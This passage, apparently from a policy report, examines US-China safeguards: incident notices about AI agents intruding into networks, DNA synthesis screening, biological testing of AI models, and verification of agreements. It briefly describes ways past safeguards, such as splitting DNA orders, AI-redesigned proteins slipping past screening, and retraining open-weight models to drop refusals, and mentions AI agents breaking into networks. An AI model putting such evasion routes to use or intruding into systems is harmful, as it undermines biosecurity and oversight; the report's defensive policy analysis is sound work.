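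The hour saved could matter if something else went wrong. Suppose a false missile alarm sounded at minute 20, just as the station went offline. Missiles would take about half an hour to arrive, so a leader who intended to fire before they landed would have to decide by about minute 50. A notice at minute 30 could still affect that decision, but one at minute 90 would come too late.

China could also make the first contact. If its officers sent the intruder's addresses to the American desk at minute 12, the desk could ask the leading AI companies whether any of them recognised the traffic, and might find the right engineers before those engineers noticed the problem. The 1971 agreement's duty to report interference works this way. The Chinese officers would need permission in advance, because no senior leader would know what had happened by minute 12.

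If the agent were Chinese and the network American, most of the delay before the notice would occur in Beijing. A company would have to report bad news, and officials would have to pass it up the chain and get approval to admit it to Washington. A standing instruction from Xi to send urgent notices without further approval would help more than any new equipment.

### False notices, silence and secrets

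A government could call a deliberate attack an accident to slow the response. It could also report incidents that never happened to see how its rival reacts, or send so many trivial notices that staff stop reading them carefully. The agreement should therefore state that a notice never limits the recipient's right to disconnect or defend its systems. Both desks should also keep a record of past notices, because one accident in a warning network is believable but three in the same year would look like disguised spying.

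Silence is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on how often China normally answers. Suppose an American president thinks there is a 1% chance that a strange Chinese intrusion is the start of an attack, and that China would ignore 90% of American messages if it were planning one. If China normally answers 95% of messages when it isn't planning an attack, an unanswered message raises the president's estimate to about 15%. If it normally answers only 20%, the estimate stays at about 1%.

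On the present record, an unanswered call is weak evidence of intent, which supports the Quincy Institute's advice not to assume that a failure to respond is hostile. But by the same calculation, a broken cable would cause more alarm as the channel became more reliable. The governments would need a second route, perhaps through their embassies, and would need to announce repairs routinely.

Either country could also stop taking part when relations worsen. War on the Rocks notes that Russia stopped sharing information on its armed forces under one European agreement in 2023. Routine notices about minor incidents may be worth sending partly because, if one country stopped sending them without explanation, the other would have a warning.

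The last difficulty is that an honest notice can give away secrets. Triolo told VOA that the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasts would depend on how the governments protect sensitive information. A sender that explains how its agent got in may reveal a flaw that its own networks share. A victim that asks about an intruder reveals that it can detect one, and an urgent question may suggest that the network is important.

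The first notice can leave much of this out. The recipient needs the addresses, the times and the fact that the agent has stopped, but it can disconnect a system without knowing which flaw the agent used. The technical desks could share the method later, once both countries had patched their own copies of the software. A victim could hide its interest in one network by asking about intrusions into several, including a few that do not matter. That would protect the secret but slow the response, because the American engineers would have more addresses to check.

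## Shared safeguards on gene synthesis and biological AI models

An incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. Governments can act earlier against engineered pathogens, because someone with a design on a computer still needs the DNA. Laboratories usually order DNA from gene synthesis companies, which build it from a text file. These companies can check the buyer and the sequence before shipping an order. American and Chinese experts have jointly asked governments to make these checks compulsory, but so far the United States requires them only for some buyers, and China has no explicit requirement.

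### What experts from both countries endorsed

The request is part of NTI and CACDA's *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation*, published in February 2026. CACDA, the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, is a formally non-governmental body in Beijing.

The statement makes seven recommendations to "the international community". Three are general: to treat misuse of biology by non-state actors as a shared priority, to assess new biological risks jointly (including those from AI), and to train the next generation of biosecurity specialists. A fourth is to invest in technical guardrails for AI used in biology. In three more specific recommendations, NTI and CACDA call for mandatory screening of DNA orders and the customers who place them, joint standards written by experts for overseeing research that could be used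 for good or harm, and rules against mirror life. Mirror life means hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, which both organisations think nobody should ever create.

The statement came out of an unofficial dialogue among academics, company staff and members of non-governmental organisations in Beijing in November 2025, according to NTI. At an online meeting of the same dialogue in January 2025, participants had discussed the "opportunities and challenges" of spreading good screening practice, NTI reported. In February 2026, the dialogue's two chairs called for legal requirements.

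Only those chairs signed: Dai Huaicheng, CACDA's secretary-general, and Jaime Yassif, then a vice president of NTI. The statement binds neither government, and its screening clause calls for rules "aligned with respective domestic laws and practices", which lets each country decide what to require. The statement includes no deadline or list of dangerous sequences. Still, the head of a Chinese arms control body would probably not have endorsed compulsory screening if Beijing strongly opposed it.

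### How a DNA maker screens an order

A gene synthesis company starts by screening the customer. Under American guidance, it can ask for the customer's institution, the person responsible for biosafety there, the intended use, and evidence such as published papers or a business licence, according to a review in a Chinese journal by Wang Leifan, Sun Tao and Zhang Weiwen (2025) of Tianjin University.

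Software then compares the order with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The 2024 American framework set the length of the stretches to check at 200 nucleotides, the letters of DNA, according to advice to makers from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). The newest American policy lowers it to 50.

Next, a person reviews the orders that the software has flagged. Many genes in dangerous organisms have ordinary functions and close relatives in harmless organisms, so most flags are false. Suppose a maker receives 100,000 orders a year, 10 of them dangerous, and its software catches 97% of the dangerous orders and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Its staff would have to review about 1,000 harmless orders to find the roughly 10 dangerous ones. This review accounts for much of the expense of screening and is the step a careless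 company would be most tempted to skip.

If the reviewer cannot resolve the doubt, the maker refuses the order. It may also report the customer to the authorities, although the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (2024) noted that no American law then required it to. Finally, the maker keeps a record so that investigators can trace an order that turns out to be dangerous.

In 2025 Wittmann and colleagues showed in the journal *Science* that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could get past screening software. After its developers patched the software, it caught on average about 97% of the redesigns most likely to work. These were computer tests, and nobody showed that the designs would be dangerous, as Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out.

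### The American rules

US screening of DNA synthesis orders began as voluntary guidance in 2010. The Biden administration tied it to federal research money, and in May 2025 Trump ordered a replacement, which left DNA makers unsure which rules would apply. The 2024 framework had set 13 October 2026 as the date for a stricter standard that would have makers check what a sequence does as well as what it resembles. Ram (2026) reports in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had still not appeared eleven days before that date.

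The White House issued the replacement on 5 November, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers and use software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. Flagged orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

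| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to screen | For makers that sell to federally funded researchers | None explicit |
| Privately funded buyers | Not covered | Not covered |
| Shortest sequence to check | 50 nucleotides | None set |
| Machines that make DNA in the laboratory | New ones must refuse jobs that approved software has not authorised | Buyers must register equipment on a state control list |
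| Records of orders | At least eight years | No period set for DNA orders |
| Penalty | Loss of funding and up to five years' exclusion | None specific to screening |

The exclusion could be a strong deterrent, because one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang Fang, 2026), a Chinese summary of an article in Science, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomed the policy, but pointed out that someone could still split an order into pieces too short to screen and place them with several makers.

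The larger gap is in privately funded orders. A DNA maker that sells only to companies and private individuals has no obligation to screen anyone, and it can undercut competitors that do. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads a DNA maker, asks Congress to regulate his own industry. Responsible companies would benefit commercially from such a law, but that does not make his argument wrong.

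Two bills would close the gap. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced S. 3741 in January 2026. It would have the Commerce Department require every gene synthesis provider to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the combined bill early in the next Congress, which starts in January 2027. Until a law passes, a future president could revise the screening rules without a vote in Congress.

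### China's law and its worry about American lists

China's Biosecurity Law took effect in April 2021. It sorts biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk. Only legally established Chinese organisations may do high- and medium-risk research, and they must first get official approval or file with the authorities. Companies are responsible for the safety of their own work. Buyers of important equipment and special biological agents on a control list must register them so that officials can trace them, according to Mondaq's *我国生物安全及人类遗传资源监管合规要点综述（2026版）* (2026).

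None of this explicitly requires DNA makers to screen their orders. Wang Leifan and her colleagues wrote in September 2025 that no national law yet required this, and no later Chinese synthesis rule has come to light. Some companies screen voluntarily. GenScript, which has large operations in China, is one of them, according to EIN Presswire's *Experts call on Agriculture Minister to close AI-enabled biosecurity gap* (2026), an Australian campaign's press release.

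The three Tianjin scholars want China to screen gene synthesis orders, but with its own database, software and platform. Their reason matters for any agreement because the American system, as they describe it, checks customers against Washington's list of restricted foreign parties and checks sequences in foreign orders against its export control list. A Chinese university could therefore fail a biosecurity check because of a trade dispute. The scholars argue that as the software spreads abroad, it extends the reach of American export law.

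This objection is reasonable, because Washington changes its lists of Chinese companies for reasons that have little to do with pathogens. In June 2026 the Pentagon listed WuXi AppTec, a large contractor to American drug companies, as a Chinese military company. It removed the company after a court order in August but did not rule out listing it again (Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026)). Beijing is unlikely to base its DNA screening on such lists.

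The two countries could screen gene synthesis orders with different software and databases, as long as both systems passed the same test. An international standard for the quality of synthetic genes, ISO 20688-2, already exists, and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, recommends that American rules align with ISO standards and build on the benchmarks NIST is developing. An agreed test could cover only pathogens and toxins, and each government could then add its own export rules without calling them biosecurity. If *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) is right that members of the treaty are already obliged to control synthetic DNA, there is also a legal basis for such a test.

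Market access would probably spread screening to large Chinese exporters faster than diplomacy, because companies that want American customers would have to follow American rules. Hopkins thinks it may, and the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* argues that this makes an agreement unnecessary. But the argument depends on Chinese companies being able to sell in America, and Washington is due by 18 December to publish a first list of Chinese biotechnology companies "of concern" under a separate law. Companies that expect to lose the American market, or that sell only inside China, have no commercial reason to meet American standards.

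### Why five tries are often enough

Suppose that 90% of the world's makers of synthetic DNA screen orders, that each of these catches 97% of bad orders, and that a buyer tries five makers at random. Each maker the buyer tries has an 87.3% chance of refusing (0.90 × 0.97), but the chance that all five refuse is only about 51% (0.873⁵), so roughly half of such buyers would get what they ordered.

The same method gives a rough comparison of the possible improvements.

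| Arrangement | Chance that the buyer gets nothing |
|---|---|
| 90% of makers screen and catch 97% of bad orders | 51% |
| 90% screen and catch every bad order | 59% |
| 90% screen, catch 97% and warn each other about refused buyers | 57% |
| All makers screen and catch 97% | 86% |
| 90% screen, catch 97%, and police stop the buyer after the first refusal | 87% |
| All makers screen, catch 97% and warn each other | 97% |

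Better detection adds little as long as one gene synthesis company in ten does not screen orders, because even if the other nine catch every dangerous order, the tenth can still fill it. Warnings between companies are also of little use unless every company heeds them, or someone acts on the first refusal before the buyer can try again.

Real makers are also less independent than this assumes. If they all used the same software, an order that got past one would get past the rest. The starting figure would then be 57%, and warnings between makers would not change it. That is a reason to let China develop its own system, provided it is good, because two different programs are less likely to miss the same sequence.

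Better detection still matters, since designs will change. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have developed an algorithm that assesses an order as a whole, whereas older tools check each fragment separately. Tin Tức's *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp* reports that it caught every disguised order in the researchers' test data with no false alarms. However, the algorithm looks for known toxins, and tools that score perfectly on their developers' own data seldom do as well on real orders.

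But coverage should come first. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out two targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation: more than 80% of makers should screen, and 90% of providers should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the world only just reached both (80% screening, and nine in ten of those catching the order), a buyer who tried five makers would be refused by all five only about 19% of the time. Sentinel Bio's other targets help explain why this might be tolerable. One is that outsiders should not be able to tell which makers would let an order through, because a buyer who knows needs only one try.

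### Sharing refusals without sharing secrets

Suppose a buyer in Chengdu orders a dangerous sequence from an American maker, which refuses. Under the new policy, the FBI may hear about it. The next day, the buyer places the same order with a Chinese maker. That maker has no way of knowing about the refusal, and the Chinese police, who could visit the buyer, do not know about it either.

Full access to each other's refusal records would solve this, but neither government would accept it. The records contain customers' names and the sequences they wanted, so an intelligence agency could use them to learn what the other country's laboratories were working on. They would also be a catalogue of dangerous orders. Chinese law is another obstacle. Wang Leifan and her colleagues say it is unclear whether data on DNA orders counts as "important data", which needs an official security assessment before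 it can leave the country.

A much smaller exchange might be enough. Each country would first collect records of refused orders from its own gene synthesis companies. When a refused buyer was in the other country, a designated office would send that country only the buyer's identity, the date and a broad reason, such as "sequence of concern, no credible use given". It would not share the sequence. The technical desks of an incident channel could pass on these notices, and police in the receiving country would decide how to respond.

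Three rules would make such notices safer to use. First, the reason for a notice would have to be biological, so a company's place on a trade blacklist would not count. Second, a notice would expire after a fixed period unless someone renewed it. Third, customers could appeal, as the Tianjin scholars also propose for screening platforms. Appeals are needed because the software in the earlier example flags 1% of innocent orders, which come from real laboratories, and a mistaken refusal in Boston should not prevent a researcher from buying from any maker in Asia.

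The hardest case is a refused buyer who works for the state. Washington would hesitate to tell Beijing that it had noticed an order from a Chinese military laboratory, and Beijing would hesitate to explain the order. The two governments could leave government laboratories out of the exchange. That would weaken it, but NTI and CACDA's shared priority is non-state actors, and an exchange limited to such actors would still catch the buyer in Chengdu.

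### Laboratory machines and makers in other countries

A benchtop synthesizer prints DNA inside the laboratory, so no outside company sees the order. In the calculation, it counts as a DNA supplier that never refuses an order, so a buyer who has one does not need to try other suppliers.

The new American policy addresses this by requiring the machine to block any job that NIST-approved software has not authorised, with a few exceptions for offline use. But the rule applies only to new machines. According to Wang Fang's summary, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told Science that many older ones are already in use, and that the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy them back.

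China may have the better way to track old synthesizers. If it put synthesizers on the control list under its Biosecurity Law (they may already be on it), it would learn who had bought each one, including second-hand buyers. The United States could copy the register and China could copy the permission rule, without either revealing anything to the other.

The permission rule creates a problem with trade secrets, because a drug company may not want its machine to send a valuable new sequence to anyone for approval. American, European and Chinese researchers developed SecureDNA, a free screening service, without diplomats arranging the collaboration. It encrypts each order before comparing it with a database of hazards that customers cannot see, so the service never learns the customer's sequence. SecureDNA is probably the best existing example of a joint safeguard that protects both sides'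 secrets.

DNA makers in other countries are harder to regulate. Britain has issued guidance, and the European Union and New Zealand are taking their own steps, but a buyer can look for a maker in a country that has done nothing. The United States and China could require imported DNA to come from makers that screen. In May 2026, more than 120 people asked Australia's agriculture minister to use her existing powers to impose the same requirement. If the United States and China both adopted it, a maker elsewhere that skipped screening would lose access to two very large markets. But it might still find customers, and small packages of DNA are easy to mislabel.

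Dangerous biology also does not always begin with a DNA order. Gronvall notes that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch. She regards screening as one measure among several and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against a natural epidemic.

### Testing models with a common ruler

Gene synthesis screening stops a dangerous design when someone orders it. Safeguards on AI models could stop some of these designs, and some harmful advice, before anyone places an order. How useful those safeguards are depends on how much the models help an attacker, which experts still dispute.

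The two countries cannot simply swap their tests of AI models' biological abilities, because a good question shows which step of a dangerous procedure is hard and the answer key shows how to get past it. They could share almost everything else about the tests, such as which abilities to test, how many attempts a model gets, which tools it may use and what score should cause alarm.

The two countries would then need to know whether their separate tests measure the same thing. To calibrate the tests, an American and a Chinese laboratory could run the same open-weight model on the same harmless questions, for instance about growing a safe strain of yeast. If the Americans scored it at 60% and the Chinese at 45%, the gap would have to come from their methods, because the model and the questions were identical. Once they had found the cause, each laboratory could write its own secret questions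 about dangerous work and report only whether a model had passed the agreed threshold.

Anthropic, SecureBio and Concordia AI have much of the expertise. In 2025 Concordia AI helped the Shanghai AI Laboratory write a risk framework that includes biological thresholds. The evaluators' working group that Concordia AI set up with NTI could agree on the harmless questions.

Explaining the gap could itself reveal a better way to draw out a model's abilities. This is probably tolerable for harmless questions about yeast, but the two laboratories should agree beforehand on what they will not explain.

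Published test results can also reveal dangerous information. A table ranking open-weight models by how much they help with dangerous biology would show an attacker which one to download. Laboratories could send detailed results to the developer and the two governments, and publish only that a test took place and the method used.

### Before a developer releases the parameters

Developers testing an open-weight model before release have to assume that users will remove its refusals. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI trained the model further on biology to see how dangerous a determined user could make it, and decided that the result fell short of the company's high-risk class.

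The United States and China could agree on a joint standard under which developers run such a test and wait a set number of days between offering a model on their own servers and publishing its parameters. Moonshot waited eleven days with Kimi K3, but a month would give an outside laboratory a better chance to test the model before publication. The developer could tell both governments the date and the result without handing over the retraining data, which would be the most hazardous part of the exercise.

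Goldsmith, the Sydney governance specialist, complains that many developers outside the United States have not made the commitments that OpenAI and Anthropic have. The criticism is fair, but a standard aimed at Chinese companies would fail because Beijing sees open models as central to its AI strategy. The waiting period would have to apply equally to American open-weight models and cover only biology. Beijing might still object that a month is a long time when new models appear every few weeks. Exempting models that are no more capable than one already available would remove most of the burden, and delaying those models would not make anyone safer.

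Biological design tools need a different approach, because university groups build many of them and routinely publish them. A survey of 375 biological AI tools found safeguards in only 3%, according to the Australian press release. NTI proposes managed access, in which developers of the riskier tools let only validated users run them. If American developers validated users by nationality, they would shut out Chinese scientists and give them a strong reason to build open alternatives. If they instead validated users by institution and purpose, as DNA makers do, a Chinese hospital could qualify, and it could use the same paperwork to get access to the model and to order DNA.

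### Leaving out the most hazardous data

Developers can also leave the most dangerous data out of a model's training. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants when they trained the genome model. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024, advises developers to exclude sensitive data in fields such as biological weapons. The principle therefore has support in both countries, though the Chinese framework is advisory and most American developers decide for themselves whether to exclude such data.

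The two governments would have to share categories of dangerous biological data rather than specific files, because a list of particular datasets would show an attacker what to look for. Biologists in both countries would recognise a category such as "data linking changes in a virus to how easily it spreads between people". The category would have to be narrow, because vaccine researchers need much of the same data, and a ban on all virology would slow the work that protects people in an epidemic.

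This safeguard needs no exchange of biological data, because each developer can leave material out without sending the other anything. Such exchanges are getting harder. In November China tightened its rules on human genetic material, which foreign organisations may use only together with Chinese institutions (Global Times, *China issues revised rules on human genetic resources management to strengthen biosecurity*). An American policy of July 2026 bars federally funded researchers from some work with countries of concern (Mondaq, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*).

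Excluding dangerous biological data from a model's training is the easiest safeguard to fake, because nobody outside the company can see what went into the model. A weak answer to a dangerous question might mean that the data was missing, or only that the model had learned to refuse.

### Rules that exist only on paper

Any of these safeguards could become law and change little. The new American policy assigns NIST to write standards, test software and probe suppliers, but only "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy doubts that the money will arrive in time. A Chinese screening rule could be weakened if local officials who want their biotechnology companies to grow accepted declarations of compliance without checking them. The 2024 American framework also relied on such declarations.

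The two governments could make this harder by publishing each year how many orders their makers received, how many the software flagged, how many the makers refused and how many people worked on the reviews. These totals would not reveal any customer or sequence, but they would help show whether makers were screening, because honest screening produces many false alarms. If a country's makers handled a million orders and reported no flags at all, that would mean they were not screening.

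## Checking that each side keeps its word

A government that agreed to publish yearly totals of DNA orders and refusals could make the numbers up. The other government would want a way to check them that didn't depend on the publisher's honesty before relying on them. Every safeguard the two countries might adopt has this problem. It is fairly easy to solve for DNA orders and probably impossible for nuclear command.

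### Why inspectors could count missiles

For verification to work, an agreement has to define a breach clearly enough for both sides to recognise one. A breach also has to leave evidence that the other side can observe early enough to respond.

New START, the expired US-Russian treaty, met these conditions well. It defined exactly what counted as a deployed warhead. Twice a year the two governments exchanged data on their missiles, launchers and bombers, and each missile had its own identifying number. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile and their hosts opened its front end so that the inspectors could count the warheads, which stayed under covers that hid their design. Between visits, the governments monitored the bases by satellite. Loading enough extra warheads to matter would have taken weeks or months, so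 a few inspections a year gave useful warning.

Even so, the inspections lasted only as long as both governments wanted them. They stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

Instruments can help where counting is not enough. An earlier treaty banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but allowed another, the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) by Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory. They point out that arms control has relied on physical measurements that each side's experts can confirm for themselves, but AI has no equivalent yet.

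Software in a secret command network meets none of the three conditions. The two governments have not defined human control, outsiders cannot see the network, and an operator can change a program in seconds.

A demonstration would not help much. Suppose American officers showed Chinese visitors a warning program that refused to pass on an alarm until an officer had confirmed it. The visitors would learn only that such a program existed that day, and the Americans could remove the confirmation step by changing one setting after they left.

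The visitors could ask for a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. But they would later have to read the fingerprint again from the machines actually in use, at times they chose, and make sure that no other machine was doing the same job. No military would give a rival that access. The fingerprint also would not show whether the officer examined the alarms or only pressed the button. If the program included an advanced AI model, the visitors would still have doubts even after seeing its complete code, because according to Fujimoto and Benz nobody can yet verify whether such a model will make choices that lead to catastrophic escalation.

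### Five safeguards and the secrets behind them

Each government could publish its rules for human control of nuclear weapons, and the other could compare them with what it saw of exercises or learned from spies. Any closer check would expose how launch orders travel and how long a decision takes. For example, if Washington proved that its officers confirm every warning against a particular radar, Beijing would know which radar to blind first. Auditors with security clearance could inspect the real system for their own government, but the other government would have to trust their findings.

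A ban on AI attacks against NC3 is slightly easier to check, because the country that owns the network can see that someone has broken in, though it usually can't tell whether a person ordered it. The accused government could explain the break-in only by admitting that its AI had broken the rule or that it had deliberately entered a nuclear network, and most governments would deny both.

Incident notices are more promising because the recipient can check them against its own evidence. If Chinese defenders had found ten break-ins by American AI agents on their own, and American notices had covered eight of them, Washington would seem to be reporting about 80% of cases. Ten cases give only a rough estimate (the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%), but it would improve as cases accumulated over the years. China could do this calculation privately, and would not have to reveal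 what its defenders can detect unless it decided to complain. A missing notice would not prove bad faith, because the American side might not know about the break-in yet. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice the Medicare break-in.

Outsiders testing a released AI model should use ordinary accounts, because its developer might give known testers a more cautious version. Open-weight models allow a stricter check, because testers could use the published file's fingerprint to confirm whether it is the same file a laboratory tested before release. For closed models with restricted access, a foreign tester might have to rely on the developer's word.

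Gene synthesis screening does best on all three conditions. An undercover customer can see whether a maker refuses an order or ships it, and regular tests would expose a careless maker within months.

| Safeguard | What someone could check | Who could check it | Secret at risk | Prospects (a judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Published rules and visible exercises | Intelligence agencies; a country's own auditors | Launch procedures and their weak points | Very poor |
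| No AI attack on NC3 | Whether an intruder got in | The country that owns the network | What its defenders can detect | Poor |
| Incident notices | Whether known break-ins led to a notice | The country affected | What its defenders can detect, if it complains | Fair |
| Gene synthesis screening | Whether makers refuse test orders | Inspectors posing as customers | Which makers fail | Good |
| Testing models for biological risk | Whether a released model gives dangerous answers | Any laboratory with access to the model | Test questions and gaps in the model's safeguards | Fair; better for open-weight models |

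### Fifty-nine test orders

To check screening, inspectors could pose as customers and order harmless sequences that a maker's software should still stop. They would pick makers at random from a full list and give no warning.

Suppose makers wrongly filled 5% of such orders. They would have a 95% chance of handling one test order correctly, but only a 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, chance of handling 59 in a row correctly. If the inspectors placed 59 orders and makers handled all of them correctly, the inspectors could therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 5%.

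If *p* is the highest failure rate the two governments would tolerate, they need the smallest number of orders *n* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ is below 0.05. For a rate of 1%, that is 299 orders. The same formula works for other records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies it to data centres, where 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreported one record in 1,000.

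The stricter target is probably worth the extra orders. If makers wrongly filled 5% of dangerous orders, a buyer who placed five of them would succeed at least once about 23% of the time. At 1%, the buyer would succeed about 5% of the time. Inspectors should also decide in advance whether to allow a single failure. Allowing one raises the number of orders needed to reach the same conclusion about the 5% rate from 59 to 93, so inspectors who find one failure in 59 orders cannot dismiss it as bad luck.

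The result depends on which orders the inspectors place and which makers they test. Fifty-nine orders for the same sequence would mostly test one entry in a database, so the orders have to vary. The test also doesn't cover makers missing from the list, or disguises cleverer than the inspectors' own. And if a government chose the makers and warned them, its industry could get a perfect score while hardly screening at all.

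For this reason the other country, or a laboratory in a third country that both trust, should choose which makers to test. NIST already has the job of testing American suppliers, and a Chinese agency could do the same. The two governments would exchange only the totals, and the names of makers that failed would go only to their own government.

No one could draw such a sample for nuclear command, because it would require many real decisions to choose from and no leader has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945. Exercises are a poor substitute because the officers know they are exercises and have rehearsed them. A test realistic enough to fool them would be a false nuclear alarm, which is the danger the safeguard is meant to prevent.

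The inspectors would also need too many exercises. At one a month, they would take almost five years to complete the 59 successful exercises needed to show a failure rate below 5%, and the software would have changed by then. A 5% failure rate would still be far too high for a nuclear launch. The inspectors would need 2,995 successful exercises, or about 250 years of testing, to show that the rate was below one in 1,000.

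### What happened to the biological weapons ban

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, but its members never agreed on how to check compliance. UN News' *Terrorists potentially target millions in makeshift biological weapons ‘laboratories’, UN forum hears* (2018) noted that members do not have to let outsiders look for illegal stockpiles. The convention had a handful of administrators at the time, while the organisation that oversees the chemical weapons ban had a staff of 500.

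The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and then broke it. It expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. The 1979 anthrax accident made Western governments suspicious, but they learned how large the programme was mainly from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

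Talks on a legally binding protocol, with declarations and visits to laboratories, began in the 1990s. They collapsed in 2001, when the Bush administration rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch a determined cheat and would put the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories at risk. Fujimoto and Benz blame the long failure on three features that biology shares with AI: companies as well as governments do the work, more and more people can do it, and most of it has peaceful uses.

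China has long called for a return to talks on a binding protocol and blames Washington for blocking them. This position is easy to hold while Washington refuses, so we cannot tell from it which inspections Beijing would accept.

On 23 September 2025 Donald Trump seemed to change American policy. The Carnegie Endowment reported that he told the UN General Assembly his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Carnegie noted that American officials had for decades given vague answers to requests for binding verification, and that Russia called the proposal "brilliant". A month later the United States (2025) told the assembly's disarmament committee that it wanted to apply modern tools, "especially AI", to enforcement, verification and implementation.

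The details were slow to arrive. The United States held an event in Geneva that December, and its flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as a discussion question. CBW Events (2025), which reports on the convention's meetings, found many aspects unresolved but saw the presence of a senior State Department official as a sign of political interest. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2025) criticized the lack of any concept note or working paper after the speech. It also reported that Russia, which had praised the idea, blocked the agenda of that month's meeting.

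Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI cannot create a verification regime that members have not agreed to, but could help them collect and compare information. Software might, for example, compare a country's declarations with its scientists' publications and find an undeclared laboratory. This would help catch careless omissions, but it would have done much less against the Soviet programme, whose managers controlled what the institutes declared and published.

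The convention's members have been negotiating again since 2022, in a working group where any agreement needs everyone's consent. By the end of the group's August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of a draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), but none of it binds them until they accept the whole text. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the American delegation questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the conference that set up the group, warned that "the whole process risks imploding" without an agreement.

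China and the United States also disagreed over a reference to the Tianjin guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists that Tianjin University wrote with Johns Hopkins and an international network of science academies. The United States proposed deleting the reference. China said it had already accepted "acknowledge" in place of "endorse" and could not weaken the wording further. If the two governments cannot agree to mention a voluntary code that experts from both countries helped write, they are unlikely to agree on inspections soon.

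The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a conference of all members in 2027. Even if the group succeeds, progress would be modest, because the draft proposes another group to discuss verification, and delegates were still arguing over what that group could discuss. A US-China arrangement on gene synthesis should not wait until the convention has inspectors.

### Two promises nobody could enforce

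In June 1998 Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed that their countries would not aim nuclear missiles at each other. China had wanted a mutual promise of no first use, but the United States refused. Neither country could check whether the other had kept the pledge, because a target is a setting in a missile's guidance computer, and crews could change it back within minutes. The pledge had a small benefit, since an American missile launched by accident would probably have flown towards open ocean. It did not limit the number of missiles, slow a deliberate attack, or change either country's war plans. A promise about software in NC3 would be hard to check for the same reason, since neither country could see whether the other had changed its software.

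The 2015 pledge against stealing trade secrets covered activity that outsiders could more easily see, because companies and the security firms they hired could detect break-ins without China's permission. One of those firms, FireEye, reported that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen steeply, but that the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. American criminal charges against Chinese officers, a reorganisation of the Chinese military and the threat of sanctions may each have contributed. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge.

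The pledge may have helped reduce break-ins for a while, though nobody can separate its effect from other causes. It also gave Washington a specific commitment to accuse Beijing of breaking. But violations were hard to judge because they depended on motive. Spying for military purposes was still allowed, and a stolen plan for an aircraft engine looked the same whether the purpose was military or commercial. A rule barring all AI agents from nuclear networks would therefore be easier to judge than one that depends on who gave the order.

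### Trying out the instruments together

The United States and the Soviet Union once solved part of their verification problem by testing the measuring instruments first. In 1974 they agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States did not ratify the treaty, partly because it suspected Soviet tests of exceeding the limit. The two governments also disagreed about how to measure the tests. The Americans wanted to bury a cable near the explosion, while the Soviets favoured instruments that record shock waves from a distance.

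In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan a month later. Both sides' methods were used at both sites, so each team could see how the other's method worked and how far the results differed. The governments agreed on detailed verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December. Mikhail Gorbachev's wish for better relations mattered at least as much as the measuring equipment, but the experiment gave the governments data that both sides had collected, where before they had argued about instruments.

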